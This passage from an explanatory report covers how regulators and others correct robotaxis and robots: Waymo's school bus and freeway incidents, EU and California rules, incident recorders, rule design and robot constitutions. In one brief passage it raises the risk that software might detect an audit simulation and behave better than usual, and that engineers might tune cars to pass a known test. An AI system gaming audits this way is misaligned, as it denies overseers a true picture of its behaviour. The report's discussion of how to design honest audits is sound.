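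A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, but a wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children. Waymo could have a second assistant confirm every "No", or have the car wait as long as its own cameras show something that might be a stop arm. Either rule would cause some needless waiting, which seems a minor drawback near a school bus.

### Whether the cars did better than human drivers

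When Waymo announced the recall, it said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated the claim in January in a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Peña said that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the violations had led to a collision, and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year.

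Human drivers set a low standard. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had people at the wheel. But comparing people with robotaxis requires the number of violations per encounter for both, and Waymo has not published these rates for Austin.

Waymo's cars may well have done worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses in autumn 2025, based on a rough comparison using the district's figures. After the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, violations fell to a little over 7,000 a year, or about 195 per school week. Waymo's cars accounted for about 1.5 a week that autumn, or 0.8% of the total. They did worse than human drivers if they made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that came upon a stopped bus. Waymo's 3,067 cars were spread over several cities, so they probably made up well under 1% of Austin's traffic, even though a robotaxi spends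 far more of the day on the road than a private car.

Waymo has much stronger evidence on crashes. It reports 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* reports that an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes per mile in four cities, including Austin. A car that is very good at avoiding collisions can still break the school bus law, which requires everyone to stop because a child may step out where no driver or sensor can see them in time.

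### The outcome since March 2026

By early March, the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

| Period | Tickets in Austin | School weeks (approximate) | Tickets per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Mid-November 2025 to early March 2026 | 6 | 13 | 0.5 |
| After March 2026, to early November | None, according to Waymo | 20 | 0 |

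At the autumn rate, the district would have issued about 19 tickets in the second period, so the fall to six is too large to be luck, although the tickets did not stop until spring. The November update probably contributed to the improvement, and later software changes may have helped too. The number of tickets also depends on how much Waymo drives near the buses, which the table does not include.

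On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a *recall query*, a review of whether an earlier remedy was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, The Straits Times reported. If the fix proves inadequate, NHTSA can press for a new or wider recall.

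NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it counted came after the software fix probably rests on incidents that Waymo disclosed and that never led to a ticket. This would explain why the finding differs from the figures from Austin, where 19 of the 25 tickets date from before the update was complete. NHTSA lists only eight citations from the district and keeps the number of incidents Waymo reported confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

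Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, it may still have reduced how often they happened. If the count runs to November 2026, it includes nearly three times as many school weeks after the update as before it that autumn. If the weekly rate had not changed, almost three-quarters of the incidents would have come after the update. A share of 55% would mean that the weekly rate had more than halved. NHTSA could settle this by publishing the total and the number of encounters, which it asked Waymo for in December 2025.

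The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so its recommendations may come in early 2027, about a year and a half after the Atlanta video.

### What the school district could and could not do

The district had more means than most bystanders, including cameras on every bus and its own police department to issue tickets. Its letter also reached NHTSA. Within four days of the letter's date, Topka (2025), who heads the agency's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would issue a recall. Like Waymo, the district is now a party to the NTSB's investigation, so it can contribute evidence.

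The tickets changed little by themselves. Waymo paid all 25 on time, at $300 each, for a total of $7,500. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A fine has no effect on a robotaxi unless somebody at the company tells the engineers about it. The tickets were more useful as evidence, because each one gave a date and place and had supporting video.

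The district could not stop the service, even for an hour. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 Texas law bars any "political subdivision" from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. This applies to both the school district and the city. The city collects reports from its 311 line and other departments without validating them, passes safety risks on to the companies and publishes a log, which had 230 entries by March 2026.

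A state agency can now take driverless cars off the road, a power the district lacked. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to run driverless cars commercially, and has had to certify that the cars can obey traffic law. The department can suspend or revoke the authorisation, and it takes safety complaints from the public online, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). If the violations began again, the district could send its videos to the department.

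The district's demand would have kept Waymo off the streets for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo might have accepted a narrower restriction. The district knows where and when each bus stops, so it could have given Waymo a timetable of streets to avoid for a few minutes at a time. This would have prevented many encounters with buses and made trips only slightly longer, though late buses would have made the timetable unreliable. No one with authority over both the district and Waymo was there to propose this arrangement.

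### Reporting duties in the European Union

In the European Union, the AI Act makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for noticing faults. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to plan and run *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Some of the data will come from deployers. For the robot in the hospital corridor, the manufacturer would have to look for patterns in its stoppages instead of waiting for a porter to complain.

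Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
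|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule protects evidence that a quick software update might destroy. The provider can still repair a dangerous fault the same day if it tells the authority first. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall or withdrawal from the market.

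Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so their practical effect is postponed, like that of Articles 14 and 26, until December 2027 for software that manages workers and August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. Makers of medical devices already report accidents under their own legislation, so Article 73 only adds a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. Comparable duties will apply to most hospital carts and warehouse robots only through machinery law.

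The definition of a serious incident leaves a gap for near misses, much like the one in the American order. A cart crushing a porter's hand would probably qualify, but a cart narrowly missing a patient every week would not. If the Act covered robotaxis, a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone would probably not qualify. The manufacturer's monitoring should pick up such near misses, but whether anyone outside the company hears of them depends largely on whether the company thinks they show a risk or a breach of the Act's requirements.

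Robots that count as machinery will have new rules sooner. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine is dangerous, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities immediately, although the Regulation sets no deadline in days.

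Some of the Regulation's safety requirements deal directly with machines that learn after delivery and act with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and the space in which it may move.
- Its safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions, and someone must keep those data for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

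Machines in general must also keep a log of the safety software versions installed after sale, for five years after each upload. With such a log, an inspector could have checked within minutes which of Waymo's cars had the November update, whereas the Austin district could only ask the company.

The Regulation also affects deployers who make their own repairs. Anyone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan, and so creates a new hazard that requires extra protection, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified part or machine. A hospital that edits a map with the supplied tools is unlikely to take on these duties, but one that hires a programmer to shrink the safety margin could. Machines already on the market on 20 January 2027 stay under the old directive, so many workplaces will have robots under both sets of rules for years.

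### An ethical black box

Investigators can only explain a robot's behaviour if somebody recorded it. In "The Case for an Ethical Black Box" (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry a standard recorder, equivalent to an aircraft's flight data recorder, that continuously stores what the robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state. They call the box ethical because they think it would be wrong to put robots among people without a way to find out why one hurt somebody, not because the box makes moral judgements itself.

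For the blocked hospital corridor, the record might show that the robot measured a gap of 80 cm and waited because it needed 90 cm. If a tape measure also gave 80 cm, an engineer could rule out a dirty sensor. Without the record, the engineer would have to recreate the blockage or ask the manufacturer.

Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a draft open standard for such a recorder in social robots in 2022, and researchers have built prototypes. No manufacturer appears to have adopted the standard for a robot on sale. Some existing rules require part of what Winfield and colleagues proposed. United Nations rules for cars that keep their own lane on motorways require a device that records when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over, but not why it steered as it did. The Machinery Regulation's one-year record of safety decisions comes closer, but it covers only some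 machines. Manufacturers need to show the record only to national authorities that give a reason for asking, so a person injured by a robot has no right to see it under this rule.

In the school bus case, access to data was a bigger obstacle than a lack of recording. Waymo could trace the fault to a particular release, and the NTSB could establish what query the car sent, what the assistant answered and when the other vehicles passed. But Waymo held most of this information, and the district knew about the violations only because it had its own cameras. For robotaxis, the most valuable part of the proposal is therefore access for independent investigators, in a format they can read without the manufacturer's help. Small robots often keep much poorer logs, so the recorder itself would be a significant improvement for them.

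A recorder in a care home would also capture residents undressed, confused or talking about their families. It could keep less of this by storing only distances and decisions where video isn't needed, and by overwriting the data after a few days unless someone reports an incident. The person who reports it should be able to have the data preserved immediately. Otherwise, if the complaint took two weeks to reach the manufacturer, the data would already have been overwritten.

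## Emergency instructions, police notices and permit restrictions

The Austin school district could not order Waymo's cars to keep away from its buses. California gives some people outside the companies that run driverless cars this kind of power, and it sets deadlines for the companies. The legislature created these powers in 2024 with Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), and they took effect on 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted detailed rules that April.

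### Three ways to reach a driverless fleet

If a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine during a gas main fire, a firefighter can phone the company on a dedicated emergency line or speak to its staff through a two-way voice link in the car, and staff must respond within 30 seconds. To keep other robotaxis away, an emergency official can send the company an *emergency geofencing message* that marks out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. If a police officer sees a robotaxi drive round a barrier, the officer can write a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours.

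The table combines the law, as described in Plural's *AB 1777* (2024), with the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| Route | Who may start it | What the company must do | What can follow if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | Police, firefighters and other emergency officials | Respond within 30 seconds | No specific penalty announced; the DMV has general powers over permits |
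| Geofencing message | An emergency response official | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | The DMV may restrict or suspend its permit |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer who observes an alleged traffic violation while the car is driving itself | Send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours and correct the behaviour | The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit |

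A geofencing message lets emergency responders move a whole fleet from a distance, without having to show that any car has done something wrong. This would have been useful in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, because one message can replace hundreds of calls. But a car that has stopped because its software cannot determine how to proceed may also be unable to leave.

A road worker whose site a robotaxi has just entered can't start any of the three routes, and neither can a resident. They have to persuade an official to act for them. The notice is also weak because it relies on the company to forward a complaint about itself to the DMV. If the company didn't, the DMV might not find out unless the police had kept a copy and somebody compared the records.

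The deadlines apply only to the companies. Once a notice arrives, the DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must correct, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). The DMV does not appear to have set itself a time limit for this, or to have published how often officials have used any of the routes since July.

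### What changed after public comments

The California DMV took comments on its draft rules for 45 days in spring 2025, then for 15 days on each of two revised versions the following winter. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records an objection that the draft geofencing duty went beyond the law. The department agreed and changed the definition so that the company must "issue direction to its fleet" for as long as the emergency official specifies.

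The company therefore has two minutes to send the order, but the cars may take longer to leave, and some may still be arriving. At 25 miles an hour, a robotaxi covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so one several blocks from the fire could reach it before the company missed the deadline. When the DMV announced the rules, it described a stricter duty, under which any car inside the area must leave and no other may enter. It said the penalty for a breach would depend on the circumstances, which leaves it free to excuse a car hemmed in by fire engines.

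The DMV made several other changes after objections from companies or other commenters. It redefined remote assistants and remote drivers to match an industry standard. It now asks companies to describe the evidence for their cars' safety without submitting all of it, since it can be long and highly technical. But it kept a rule that largely confines heavy driverless trucks to roads with speed limits above 25 miles an hour, with exceptions for direct routes between places such as depots and fuelling stations.

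The change that matters most for correction is that companies no longer report every time a test driver switches off the self-driving system. They now report only takeovers made because a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. The DMV decided that the old reports gave little insight into safety, which is plausible because many takeovers were routine or precautionary. However, a company might not count a takeover from a car that misread a row of traffic cones while its sensors and computers all worked, and misread cones soon became the DMV's main concern about Waymo.

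### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, and by the following autumn it was doing so in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The dates below come from Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA, Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

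| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reaches every driverless car |
| 29 July | Freeway rides restart |
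| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause in all its freeway markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In May, Elliot Slade was a passenger in a car that entered a construction zone. He told CBS News that there were signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

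Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. For instance, a car avoiding a merging lorry might swerve through the gap between two cones. The June software improved how the cars recognised construction zones, ranked those zones above other hazards, and slowed a car that might already be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to make cars less likely to enter planned closures and to let remote assistants do more to help any that did.

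Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, more than a month before the press reported that rides had restarted. The June date may refer to driving without passengers. Service on Bay Area freeways was due to follow within days of the July restart (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block the car with their patrol cars, and that the Highway Patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

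The emergency line would have been of little use to those officers, because a car at 70 miles an hour travels nearly 0.6 miles in the 30 seconds that Waymo has to respond. Remote assistance has the same limitation. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed out that a car at that speed has only fractions of a second to react, so any delay in reaching a remote operator is a serious problem. On a freeway, the car itself therefore has to recognise cones, patrol cars and an officer's raised hand.

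Another recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned hand signals. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents* reports that on 8 May, one of its cars followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but had a collision after something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, six months after the collision. The fix was either too late or insufficient to help on Interstate 280 that same day.

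Waymo had also tried a smaller restriction before the DMV stepped in. On 6 November it narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

The DMV's order came two days after that. It applies to both of Waymo's California permits for driverless cars, one for commercial service and one for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering places where people were working. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From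 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

The DMV's description fits the record better. Waymo's recall reports list 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The two rates are similar, despite the June fix between them. Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, in which case the risk per mile fell. Each car endangered the crew working behind the cones, but the incidents came in clusters, with seven cars entering closed lanes on one day in May, so the totals are weaker evidence of a trend than 24 separate failures would be.

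By 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed lanes, and its driverless cars were still off the freeways.

### What would count as effective correction

The restriction has no end date, and Waymo must demonstrate "effective corrective actions" before the DMV lifts it. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that the driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and will review the corrections before it decides. The DMV does not appear to have published the standard Waymo must meet.

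New software alone cannot meet this condition, since Waymo installed new software in June. That month, Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, questioned how the company checks its quick fixes. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he asked why such fixes were so hard to get right and whether there had been others the public never heard about. The autumn incidents later gave his first question more force.

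To make a convincing case, Waymo would first need to diagnose the failures, because each possible cause calls for different tests. The June remedy may have worked only for some cone layouts, a later software release may have undone part of it, or the autumn closures may have caused a new kind of error. Waymo could show the DMV how the corrected software handles recordings of all 24 incidents and explain why the earlier software failed in each.

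Supervised driving on real freeways would provide some evidence, but a test without incidents could easily mislead. Suppose 500 driverless cars each met two lane closures a night during those 40 days in the autumn. The 11 incidents would then have come from 40,000 encounters, a failure rate of about one in 3,600. If Waymo tested 50 cars with specialists behind the wheel for 30 nights, again with two closures a night, cars that were no better than before would still have about a 44% chance of getting through all 3,000 encounters without trying to enter a closed lane. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 11,000 encounters without an incident, or 110 nights, to show that the cars had improved.

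Staged tests could reduce this greatly if the diagnosis is right. Waymo could close a stretch of test track with cones at different spacings, in the dark and in rain, with a lorry cutting in just when a car is most likely to swerve. Highway Patrol officers could stage a rolling traffic break. Ideally, the DMV or the officers would choose some of the layouts without telling Waymo beforehand, since engineers can tune software to pass a test they have already seen.

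Takeovers during supervised driving also need careful counting. A specialist who sees a car drifting towards the cones will take the wheel before anyone learns whether it would have entered the coned-off area. The cautious approach is to count every such takeover as a failure unless a simulation shows that the car would have stayed out. The ordinary reporting rules might not cover these takeovers, so the DMV should specifically ask for reports of them. Its new rules allow it to request information about particular incidents.

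It should also ask how fast the cars travel inside a closed lane. No software will recognise every closure, but a car that enters at 10 miles an hour and stops is much less dangerous to a road crew than one that enters at 60. A low entry rate and a low speed together would be better evidence than either alone.

The DMV could then reopen the freeways gradually. The April rules let it limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. It could start with 50 cars on one freeway in daylight and require Waymo to report, within a day, every entry into a closed lane. This would resemble the staged introduction that van de Poel recommends, with a regulator deciding when the next stage begins.

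### Whether notices without fines are too weak

Police notices carry no automatic fine. AB 1777 would originally have let the police ticket driverless cars, but legislators weakened it late in the process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Peter Finn of the Teamsters union, which represents many professional drivers, complained that companies would get "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". Arizona and Texas let officers cite a car's registered owner even when nobody is in the car.

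Experience in Texas suggests that Finn overestimated the effect of tickets. Austin's 25 school bus tickets cost Waymo $7,500 in total. The company gives more than half a million rides a week, so it could have covered this by adding a cent and a half to each ride for one week. To give the company a reason to change its software, fines would have to be far larger or rise steeply with each repeat violation.

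Police send notices to an agency that can take away a company's freeway access or its whole permit, which could cost the company much more revenue than any traffic fine. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, told CBS News in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that this was the only way to force companies to do better.

The threat works only if the DMV counts the notices and acts on them. *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* (Jacobs) reports the department's statement that it may restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the manufacturer cannot remedy the problem. The statement does not specify how many notices or how much time that would take. The freeway case does not help settle this, because the DMV's public explanation for the restriction cited the incidents and did not mention notices. Police officers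 may also stop writing notices if they never hear what resulted. Publishing the number of notices for each company, with the corrections that followed, would probably do more good than a $300 fine.

### Whether restrictions remove a safer driver

Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. If its cars are that much safer, keeping them off freeways could endanger more people than it protects, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said the data show automated vehicles are still safer than people, though they often fail to understand context.

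The objection is serious, but the figures do not show that it applies to freeways. They cover all of Waymo's driverless miles, and its cars had carried passengers on freeways for less than a year in total, with two interruptions. Driving past people on foot at 70 miles an hour is a different task from driving through a city at 25, and an average over all roads can hide a particular danger.

It also matters who bears the risk. Passengers can choose a robotaxi because they think it is safer than the alternative, while road workers get none of the convenience and rely on drivers to respect the cones. Even if the cars prevented more injuries among passengers than they caused among road crews, the DMV would have good reason to insist that Waymo fix a fault it already knew about.

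The restriction does fairly little harm because it applies only to freeways. Waymo's cars still run on California's surface streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from. By contrast, in October 2023 the DMV suspended all the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The freeway restriction mainly affects longer journeys, and Koopman expects it to hurt the company most on airport trips. Passengers on those trips lose the claimed safety advantage only if they switch to a human driver instead of taking a slower Waymo on surface streets.

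Until somebody understands why Waymo's partial measures failed, the DMV's complete stop on freeways is safer than a narrower restriction, such as barring the cars only at night or only near planned roadworks. The November incidents came after the June fix and an earlier restriction, and three of them came after Waymo had narrowed its own operations.

### One state's order and the rest of the country

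Passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin also lost freeway rides, although the DMV has no authority outside California. Nobody in those cities elected the officials who made the decision. If other states routinely follow the strictest one, a single agency could set national policy on a technology that some states would rather encourage.

In this case, Waymo chose to extend the pause, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. It had good reasons to do so even without pressure from California. Its cars run closely related software everywhere, and the first six incidents of the year happened in Arizona. If a car had hit a road worker in Phoenix a week after California declared an imminent hazard, Waymo would have struggled to explain to a jury why it had stopped in only one state. Its second freeway recall also applies nationally, because recalls cover the vehicles wherever they are.

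California's influence could also be a problem when the DMV lifts the restriction. Waymo will probably want to return to freeways elsewhere, and other states may accept California's judgement without seeing the evidence. The tests might not have covered dust storms in Arizona or sudden downpours in Miami. Publishing the test results would let each state check whether they apply to its own roads.

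The DMV should also publish such orders sooner. It issued this one on 11 November, but the public learned of it only on 17 November, from a newspaper. If a hazard is imminent enough to justify banning the cars, passengers and other states' regulators should hear about it the same day.

### A limit on cars per remote operator

California may also limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor at a time, under Senate Bill 1246 (SB 1246). State Senator Dave Cortese, who introduced the bill, called driverless cars "unfinished technology" and argued that the remote operator is the nearest human when there is no driver. The bill's fate is unclear. CBS News described it as a proposal when the DMV adopted its rules in April, and any bill that had not passed both houses by 31 August died with the two-year session.

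The DMV's rules already set licensing and training standards for remote staff, so the bill would mainly add a limit on the number of cars per assistant. With a limit of 20, Waymo would have needed 150 people on duty for its 3,000 cars in February 2026, instead of about 70. That would shorten queues in an emergency like the San Francisco power cut, but most of the extra staff would have little to do on an ordinary day.

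A ratio is also hard to define. Waymo's assistants do not watch a fixed group of cars, so the company could argue that they monitor none. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer would avoid this problem. It would apply the idea behind the 30-second emergency line to requests from the cars, and let each company decide whether to meet the limit with more staff or with cars that need less help. The DMV would have to check waiting times during blackouts and large fires as well as on average, because a company with a short average wait could still leave many cars stranded in an emergency.

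## Turning public goals into rules, objectives and tests

After an order to correct a robot, somebody still has to define correct behaviour. Almost everyone agrees that robotaxis should protect children near school buses, but an engineer cannot work out from that goal alone how long a car should wait or what it should do if a fire engine arrives behind it.

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) proposed adding a social contract to human oversight. One pilot can supervise an autopilot because everyone on board wants the plane to land safely, but software that drives thousands of cars affects groups who want different things. Under the social contract, the people affected bargain over which values should guide the machine and how to share the benefits and burdens. They also need a way to monitor whether the machine behaves as agreed.

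Road safety has always involved trade-offs. As Rahwan points out, a speed limit of zero would end all crashes, but also all driving, so regulators look for a balance that society will accept. Anyone can read a speed limit and object to it, but many small design choices in a self-driving car may shift risk from passengers to pedestrians without anyone noticing.

### From a goal to a requirement

| Step | What it could mean near a school bus | How it can fail |
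|---|---|---|
| Agree the goal | No robotaxi hits a child who is getting on or off | People agree on the words but mean different things |
| Settle the trade-offs | Passengers and following traffic wait, with a few agreed exceptions | Those who bear the risk are absent |
| Write a measurable requirement | The car stays stopped while the red lights flash or the stop arm is out | The measure covers only part of the goal |
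| Build it in | Waiting takes priority over clearing the road | Another function overrides it |
| Test it | Staged encounters, then monitoring on real roads | Engineers tune the software to the test |
| Revise it | Someone reviews the requirement after new incidents | Nobody has the job of reopening it |

The trade-off is easy to settle in this case. In the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars with 1,500 school bus encounters a day, a 60-second wait at each one would delay passengers by a total of 25 hours a day, assuming one passenger per car. The wait lowers children's risk of being killed. American legislatures made this choice for human drivers long ago. No legislature has decided how long a delivery robot may stand at the foot of a wheelchair ramp, so its manufacturer decides.

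The requirement is hard to write well. A car could stop as required but so close to the bus that it hides a crossing child from other drivers. If officials measured success by the number of tickets, a company could improve its score by avoiding districts with cameras on their buses. Even a good requirement can fail when engineers implement it, as when Waymo's function for keeping out of the way of buses overrode the duty to wait.

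Rahwan argues that auditors should test the software's behaviour rather than read its source code, because learned behaviour depends on data as well as code. An auditor could run a car through simulated traffic to see whether it protects passengers by endangering cyclists. But software might detect the simulation and behave better than usual, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests. Rahwan therefore wants audits to continue on real roads after approval.

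### Weights and ordered rules

Engineers can build in a trade-off with weights, as in the example of the robot arm carrying a mug, but here the weights apply to penalties and the robot chooses the option with the lowest total. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 to the total and each broken law adds 50.

| | Wait for the bus | Pass the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 60 seconds | None |
| Laws broken | None | 1 |
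| Weighted cost | 60 × 1 = 60 | 1 × 50 = 50 |

The car passes the bus. A weight of 50 means that the car will break the law whenever doing so saves more than 50 seconds. The engineers may never have intended this. Perhaps they chose 50 because it worked well in trials where buses stopped for half a minute.

Raising the weight to 10,000 would keep the car waiting for up to 2 hours and 47 minutes, but it would also change how the car behaves when its software is uncertain. If the software estimated a 1% chance that a parked bus was loading children, the expected penalty for passing would be 100, so the car would wait for up to 100 seconds behind an empty bus. That might be acceptable near a school, but it would be a nuisance if the same weight applied to every traffic law, including the one against crossing a solid line to get round a parked van.

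In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed an alternative called a rulebook. The rules have an order of priority, and each measures how badly a possible course of action would violate it. The software compares two actions on the higher rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. If obeying the law ranks above avoiding delay, waiting violates the higher rule by 0 and passing violates it by 1, so the car waits whether the delay is 60 seconds or 600.

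A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked, so a regulator could fix the most important priorities and let a company or city add local rules beneath them. Ranked rules are also easier to debate in public than numerical weights. A councillor can object to a ranking that puts avoiding delay above obeying the law, but would struggle to see what is wrong with a weight of 50.

Strict priority causes trouble when the higher rule is only slightly at stake. If a school bus's stop arm jams after the children have gone, the car waits until somebody fixes it. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a parked bus is loading outranks any delay. Designers can tell the software to ignore chances below some threshold, but choosing the threshold is much the same problem as choosing a weight. Exceptions also multiply. Letting a fire engine through requires a rule above the traffic law, and that rule needs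 limits so the car does not drive into the children to make room. If two rules are not ranked against each other and favour different actions, the rulebook does not determine which action the car should take.

The best-known ordered rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, note that a robot surgeon that took this law literally might refuse to make a life-saving cut. They also retell "Runaround", in which a robot ordered to fetch fuel circles the pool because it senses danger there. Under a strict ordering, the robot would fetch the fuel, since Asimov's laws put orders above a robot's own safety. In the story, however, the strength of each law varies with the urgency of the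 order and the size of the danger, so the two balance and the robot gets stuck, as a weighted system might.

A sensible design would combine the methods. It could rank avoiding injury above traffic law and traffic law above convenience, then use weights to balance comfort against speed. A car that had waited unusually long could ask a remote assistant for help. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin shows that remote help needs its own safeguards.

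### Written principles for robots that use language models

In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws are in English. Robots that use language models have largely removed that obstacle. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, give the model a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language, and ask whether an instruction violates it. They also generate the rules automatically:

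1. They take a picture from a video of ordinary work in a home or office.
2. A model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The model invents several contexts for the scene, with good and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the table.
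4. The model writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes.
5. Software merges the rules, leaving out those that repeat or conflict with others.

In another process, a model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, then amends the rule to cover it. It replaced the First Law's absolute ban on injury with a duty to minimise harm, which would allow the surgery.

The ASIMOV benchmark tests the generated constitutions. Each item describes or shows a situation, followed by a question about whether a proposed instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. Amending one of the constitutions raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best score with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or none.

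That still leaves about one answer in six wrong. The score also treats refusing to fetch a clean cup and agreeing to do something dangerous as equal mistakes, although only the second could injure someone. People chose the correct labels by vote, so the score hides disagreement. When people disagree, as residents of the Swiss nursing home did about how the robot should enter a room, a majority label counts the minority's view as wrong.

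Sermanet and colleagues want different robots to have different constitutions. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person is near, while a hospital needs them to work around people. They recommend that people review and edit the rules before use, and warn that their own examples are for research only.

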